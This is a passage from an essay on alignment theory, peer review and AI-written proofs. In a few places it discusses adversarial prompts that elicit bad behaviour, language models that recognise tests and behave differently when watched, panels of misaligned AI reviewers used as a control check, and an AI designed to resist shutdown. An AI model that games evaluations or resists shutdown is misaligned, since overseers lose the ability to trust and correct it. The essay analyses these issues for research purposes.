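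This theorem proves that a bad prompt exists, just as the theorem about catastrophic Goodhart proved that a bad policy exists. The existence of a bad prompt matters more, because attackers search for one. A developer could avoid the result by limiting the length of prompts or adding a separate filter, although a filter that is itself a language model might have the same weakness. A real network may also not behave like a mixture of two parts, as the theorem assumes. Researchers could test this by measuring whether longer attacks shift a model's behaviour at the predicted rate.

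Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes a much broader claim in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He writes that a proof in his journal paper shows alignment to be "a fool's errand". He compares two functions that a model might learn. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Both fit all the evidence up to that date, so he concludes that no research can reveal which one the model has learned until it's too late. (The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one.)

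Arvan's argument is a version of the problem of induction. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many rules, including rules that change tomorrow. The same argument would show that nobody can know whether a kettle will boil water next week. It also undermines Arvan's remedy, which is to control AI as we control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. We expect those practices to work because they have worked before, which is also an inference from finite evidence.

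The argument also assumes that we can only observe the model from outside. Developers have its weights, and two models that would give different answers to the same input must differ in their weights or code. The weights and code are therefore enough evidence to determine a fixed model's function, though working out what that function will do may take far too much computation. Gross and colleagues did it for every input to their tiny transformers. The number of text prompts of limited length is finite, although Arvan describes the number of possible prompts as uncountably large. There are still far too many to test, so after this correction the obstacle is the amount of computation required rather than a logical impossibility, as with Melo and colleagues' result.

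Arvan has a better argument that doesn't depend on infinity. He says language models can tell when they are being tested and give answers they expect will satisfy the testers. If a model behaves differently during tests, its good behaviour in them is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. But how often this happens, and whether researchers can prevent or detect it, are empirical questions that his proof can't settle.

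### What a working method has to give up

These theorems are most useful to people building systems. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages in a distributed system can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the remaining computers will eventually agree. Engineers kept building such systems, knowing they had to give something up. Raft, the protocol that etcd uses, never lets the computers commit to contradictory results, but it may stop making progress while messages are slow.

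Impossibility theorems about alignment can guide designers. Someone building a checker for AI programs has to accept false alarms or limit which programs it handles. Nayebi's bound gives designers a reason to choose a few objectives carefully before they try to specify hundreds. Someone defending a chatbot that fits the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues has to restrict the prompts or add a safeguard outside the model, because making bad behaviour rarer won't be enough.

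The theorems also let us reject some claims without testing them. Suppose a company advertises a tool that identifies every harmful program and never raises a false alarm. The company must have restricted the programs, changed what counts as harm, or made a mistake, and it should be able to tell its customers which of these it did.

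## Can reviewers judge relevance, and by what criteria?

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted Turner's two best-known papers on power-seeking in 2021 and 2022. In 2026, philosophers were still disputing what the papers' theorems show about AI. The reviewers judged the papers good enough to publish, but readers can't tell from acceptance alone whether the reviewers considered how well optimal agents represent trained ones.

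### How often two committees disagree

Decisions to accept or reject papers are also fairly unreliable. In 2014 the NeurIPS organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that stayed in the experiment, or 26%. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would disagree on 2 × ¼ × ¾ of them, or 37.5%. Real committees do better than that. But if they accept a quarter each and disagree on 25%, each rejects half of what the other accepts. (The disagreements split evenly, so only the first committee accepts 12.5% of all papers, which is half of its quarter.)

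Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Reviewers' scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are only a rough measure of relevance, since people also cite papers to disagree with them. Still, the result suggests that reviewers find serious flaws more easily than they predict which sound results will matter.

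The committees recorded only overall decisions, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement was about relevance. Agreement wouldn't show that reviewers can judge relevance either, because two committees could agree simply because both assumed that trained models behave like optimal agents, and that assumption could be wrong.

### What each kind of venue misses

A conference has to find reviewers for every paper at the same time. According to the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers from a reinforcement learning conference, organizers therefore assign reviewers by availability and not necessarily by expertise. In October 2026 the journal switched to accepting papers all year, partly for this reason. The problem is probably worse for a theorem about debate or decision theory, because few people in a general reviewer pool know those subjects. A reviewer from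 outside the field may follow every line of a proof without knowing whether its assumptions are reasonable. Conference reviewers also miss errors in proofs, as they did with the convergence theorem in the Adam paper.

The organizers of the Alignment Journal, a new publication for theoretical research, think that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities, and that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the problems that motivate alignment research. They have an interest in finding fault with the alternatives, but Open Philanthropy ran into a similar problem in 2016, when it had trouble finding qualified reviewers for MIRI's papers.

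Online forums sometimes attract the right people because anyone can comment. One commenter disputed the ranking in Skalse's polynomial example, and others improved the discussion of what singular learning theory explains. But the organizers point out that experts rarely study any but the most popular posts in depth. Authors don't have to answer objections, and someone reading a post years later may miss the comment that corrects it.

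Specialist venues can also assign papers to reviewers who lack the relevant expertise. ILIAD, an alignment conference that began in 2024, took more than eight months to publish the first issue of its proceedings, which contained nine workshop papers (ILIAD, 2025). The organizers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

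### Reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organizers paid for reviews and asked for a new document called a reviewer abstract. This is a public summary in which one reviewer describes the paper's contents, strengths and limits for potential readers. It appears alongside the authors' abstract.

The organizers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. With an average of two and a half reviews, each paper cost about $850. The organizers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but the Alignment Journal reports very little conflict. At the time of that report, the organizers had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments, so the trial doesn't show whether money improves reviews.

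The instructions asked reviewers for 150 to 500 words and no overall verdict. Reviewers had to describe each deficiency explicitly instead of calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves. The reviewer abstracts for papers by Aryeh Brill and Abram Demski are good examples.

In "A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence", Brill asks why larger models do better at so many tasks. He imagines a predictor that divides a fixed capacity between circuits that each help with one task and circuits that use more capacity but help with all of them. He writes in the abstract that general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale".

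Rif A. Saurous, who wrote the reviewer abstract, considered this the most important finding, but he noted that the model leaves out training dynamics and limits on data. Brill calculates only the best way to divide the capacity, not how a system would learn to do so. Saurous thought it was unclear which parameter values are reasonable, what the practical implications are, and how strongly to believe that this is a good model of general intelligence.

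A simplified version with a single general circuit shows why the parameter values matter. Suppose the frequency of the kth most common task is proportional to 1/k², and a specialized circuit uses one unit of capacity to eliminate the error on one task. A predictor with capacity N can cover the N most common tasks, which leaves an error of roughly c/N for some constant c. Now suppose it can also buy a general circuit, which costs G units and removes a share g of the remaining error. The error is then

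(1 − g) c / (N − G),

which is less than c/N once N is greater than G/g. If G is 100 and g is 10%, the general circuit becomes worthwhile at a capacity of 1,000. If G is 10,000 and g is 1%, that happens at one million. The algebra is correct in both cases, but without measurements of G and g, nobody can use it to tell whether today's models are below the threshold or far above it.

Demski's "Communication & Trust" examines when an agent that uses updateless decision theory would keep that theory instead of modifying itself. Such an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it observed anything. Demski proves that in certain problems the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it trusts itself to follow its own advice, and he gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

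Demski writes in the abstract that earlier proofs were "not entirely satisfying" because they relied on strong assumptions. In the reviewer abstract, Daniel Alexander Herrmann warns that the new theorems also rely on strong assumptions, such as that different instances of the agent recognise each other and coordinate. The formalism also treats two copies that see different things like one agent that could have seen either. This suits updateless theories better than their rivals, so Herrmann thinks the framework is of limited use for choosing between these theories.

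Herrmann still recommends a careful reading to anyone interested in the subject. He thinks Demski's more significant contribution may be a definition of a fair decision problem, roughly one that penalizes an agent only for its decisions and not for how it reaches them. If researchers agreed on such a definition, they might be able to compare decision theories without presupposing the answer.

One reviewer, Herrmann, judged relevance by whether a paper clarified concepts. The other, Saurous, judged it by whether the model describes anything real. Both standards suit the papers they were applied to. A definition of fairness can clear up a confusion without describing an existing agent, but an explanation of why large models become more general has to be true of large models.

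These examples may be better than average, since the organizers chose them to show the value of reviewer abstracts. A third reviewer abstract, on a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, is less informative about relevance. They argue that their conjecture about random neural networks would give interpretability researchers a concrete goal. The anonymous reviewer explains this argument clearly but doesn't say whether it is good.

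### The Alignment Journal's criteria

The Alignment Journal plans to publish a reviewer abstract with every paper and to pay reviewers more than ODYSSEY did, probably between $500 and $2,000 per paper. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions (*The Alignment Journal*, 2026). At about that time, the journal listed four manuscripts under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

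The Alignment Journal has three main criteria for acceptance:

- Correctness. Readers should be able to believe the paper's claims. Proofs must be right, and authors must present caveats as prominently as their seriousness deserves, for instance in the abstract.
- Insight. The paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not generally enough.
- Value. For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now. It isn't enough that someone might find it useful one day.

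The criterion of value comes closest to relevance, but it concerns whether researchers want to read a paper rather than whether its results apply to AI systems. A theorem that engineers will never apply could meet it if enough theorists want to read the proof. Value is easier to judge than future relevance, because editors can ask researchers what they want to read but can't know which theorems will matter in 2040. A small group of theorists could also keep meeting the criterion by finding each other's work valuable.

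The journal also has a rule that a submission should make a claim whose significance would survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The claim might be a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong. Empirical work is welcome if it validates or critically examines such a claim.

Editors will normally reject some kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers. These include benchmark papers, evaluations of what models can do or tend to do that lack a conceptual advance, new training techniques justified mainly by performance, and attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. They also include interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

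The journal says it wants more negative results, such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and attempts at formalization that failed for a clear reason. Publishing these could save people a lot of time. Other researchers might never have heard about the error in Wentworth's proof if his critics hadn't published what he told them.

### Does the deletion rule favour generality over fit?

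The rule sounds like a test of relevance, but it could favour theorems that apply to everything in principle and to nothing that anyone has built. Applying it to some earlier examples shows what it might exclude:

| Finding | What survives without the particular model |
|---|---|
| A KL penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking if rewards are heavy-tailed | The whole theorem |
| Starling's rewards appear to be light-tailed | Only the method of measuring tails |
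| Flexible maps find a language algorithm in untrained Pythia models | The warning that a high score with such a map is not evidence |
| Debate stopped a Gemini-like model from fooling its judge | A hypothesis about debate that needs tests on other models |

People who want assumption audits most value evidence like the second finding. Kwa and colleagues could probably publish it under the rule because they also proved the theorem. Someone who repeated the measurement on ten newer reward models would have more trouble publishing it, since the result would be about those ten models. If nobody can publish audits, theorists have less reason to make their assumptions measurable.

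The worry is more concrete in one of the manuscripts under review, which is about when a panel of misaligned AI reviewers can safely decide whether to approve another AI's actions. Suppose an action changes two quantities, x and y, and the user cares only about x. One reviewer approves if x + y rises, and the other approves if x − y rises. Neither shares the user's goal, because the first would accept a fall in x if y rose enough, and the second would accept one if y fell enough. But if both approve, the sum of their utilities, 2x, rises, so x rises too. The manuscript proves a general version of this, with an exact condition on the reviewers' utilities.

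The theorem doesn't mention any particular model, so it passes the deletion rule easily. But a company that wanted to rely on it would have to know whether its AI reviewers have utilities at all, and whether those utilities satisfy the theorem's condition. The manuscript includes experiments with existing reviewer models, but the rule doesn't require them. Editors who relied on the rule alone could accept the theorem without asking how anyone would check its condition.

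The case for the rule is that measurements of one model go out of date quickly, and many other venues already publish them. The rule also refers to any *particular* model, so a theorem that fits no model would pass, though reviewers would still have to be persuaded that it has some significance that could last. An audit can count as "interrogation" of a theorem, particularly if it finds an assumption that is false for a whole class of systems.

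A more general theorem can also fit real systems better. According to an earlier theorem, an agent that performs almost optimally on a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, which someone can reconstruct by questioning the agent. That theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see everything relevant. A second manuscript under review drops both assumptions and doesn't require the agent to be as general. Real agents often act at random and see only part of their surroundings, so the new theorem covers more of them. Physicists apply the same relaxation test to idealizations.

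The rule therefore allows a good fit without rewarding it. Editors could correct this by asking everyone who submits a theorem to name a real system and say which assumptions hold for it, which fail, and which nobody has checked. Authors who intend a theorem only to clarify a concept could say so, and reviewers could then judge it by how well it does that.

### When software writes the proofs

Reviewers may soon shift much of their time from proofs to everything else. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results that OpenAI considered significant enough.

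OpenAI also released Lean versions of many of the proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The others depend on ordinary checking, and some had mistakes. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI said it found the problems in its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

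Lean can catch a sign error in a proof, but not a definition that fails to capture the intended concept. Suppose a paper defines an AI as correctable if it is always off one step after it receives a shutdown command, and proves that a certain training method produces only correctable AIs. If the formal model accidentally leaves no way for a command to arrive, Lean would accept the proof even though every AI satisfies the definition, including one designed to resist shutdown.

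Some of Lean's conventions can cause similar accidents. In its standard mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero. If someone defines an AI's failure rate as its failures divided by its attempts, an AI that has never attempted anything has a failure rate of zero and meets any safety limit. A reviewer can catch such mistakes by asking for one example that satisfies the definition and another that should fail it.

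Software that translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements also makes mistakes. In 2022 Wu and colleagues found that a language model translated about a quarter of a set of competition problems perfectly. Later systems had much better reported results. But in 2025 Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found discrepancies between the ordinary and formal statements of more than half the problems in miniF2F, a popular collection of competition problems with formal versions.

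They also tested the whole process, in which software reads a problem, translates it and proves the result. Researchers had reported accuracies of up to 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If failures in the two steps were independent, the process should have succeeded on about 67% of problems, but the best combination succeeded on about 36%. Models have improved since then, so current error rates are probably lower. The study still shows that software can score high on translation even when many of its statements differ in meaning from the original problems.

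Alignment papers are probably harder to translate than competition problems. Lean's library already contains standard definitions of groups and prime numbers, but there is no standard definition of honesty, power or corrigibility to compare a new one with. Authors often have to invent a definition and prove a theorem about it in the same paper, and readers should usually doubt the definition more than the proof.

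AI can also help review papers. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where all 22,977 papers that went to full review also received an AI review, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with an especially large advantage in finding technical errors. But the AI was weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said it had changed their evaluation.

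A related weakness showed up when AI agents did the research themselves. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues described two cases in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Those authors knew their questions better than anyone, although they may also have preferred their own approach. Two cases are too few to establish how often such results are rejected.

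If software produces correct proofs faster than people can decide what the proofs mean, reviewers' time will become the main constraint. Reviewing 722 papers would cost about $614,000 at ODYSSEY's rates and take about 1,800 reviews by people who understand the subject. Finding those people would probably be harder than finding the money, since the Alignment Journal was still looking for six reviewers for its first four manuscripts.

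### Waiting time, expertise and caveats

Reviewers who agree that a proof is correct can still disagree about how soon the result must have an application. Soares and Wentworth would let theorists work for years on a problem that no current system has, because they think the resulting concepts will be necessary later. Open Philanthropy's advisers were less willing to wait for applications. A reviewer who expects transformative AI within five years should put much less weight on a result that needs twenty years of further theory. Reviewers rarely state such forecasts, and editors could learn a lot by asking for them.

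They also disagree about who is qualified to judge. The Alignment Journal's senior editors include Kosoy and Murfet, and its advisers include Christiano, Irving and Krakovna. All of them know the field well, but several have built research programmes whose relevance is in dispute. Outsiders have less at stake and sometimes see problems more clearly. For example, Thorstad, a philosopher, raised the premise-shifting objection to the power-seeking theorems. But outsiders can also reject a harmless idealization because it is unfamiliar.

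A paper may need more skills than any one reviewer has. A mathematician can check the proof, someone who trains models can judge whether the assumptions are plausible, and a sceptic from another field can compare the conclusion with the theorem. The Alignment Journal plans to let people nominate themselves as reviewers and to look for others in neighbouring fields. Its editors could also record which part of the argument each reviewer was competent to judge.

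The last disagreement is about where caveats belong. Authors usually put them in a section near the end, for some good reasons. An abstract that listed every assumption would be unreadable, and specialists can often recognise an idealization from a few words. For example, Brill's abstract says that his predictor "optimally instantiates" its circuits. An expert could infer that the model leaves out training, but many readers would need Saurous's plainer statement that nothing in it learns.

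A caveat should be in the abstract if the conclusion would be false or would not apply to real systems without it, because many people read nothing else. Authors and reviewers will sometimes disagree about which caveats are that serious. Under the Alignment Journal's proposed rules, authors who can't get a reviewer abstract changed may withdraw their paper. The journal requires a public preprint, so readers could usually still find the theorem, but without the reviewer's warning.
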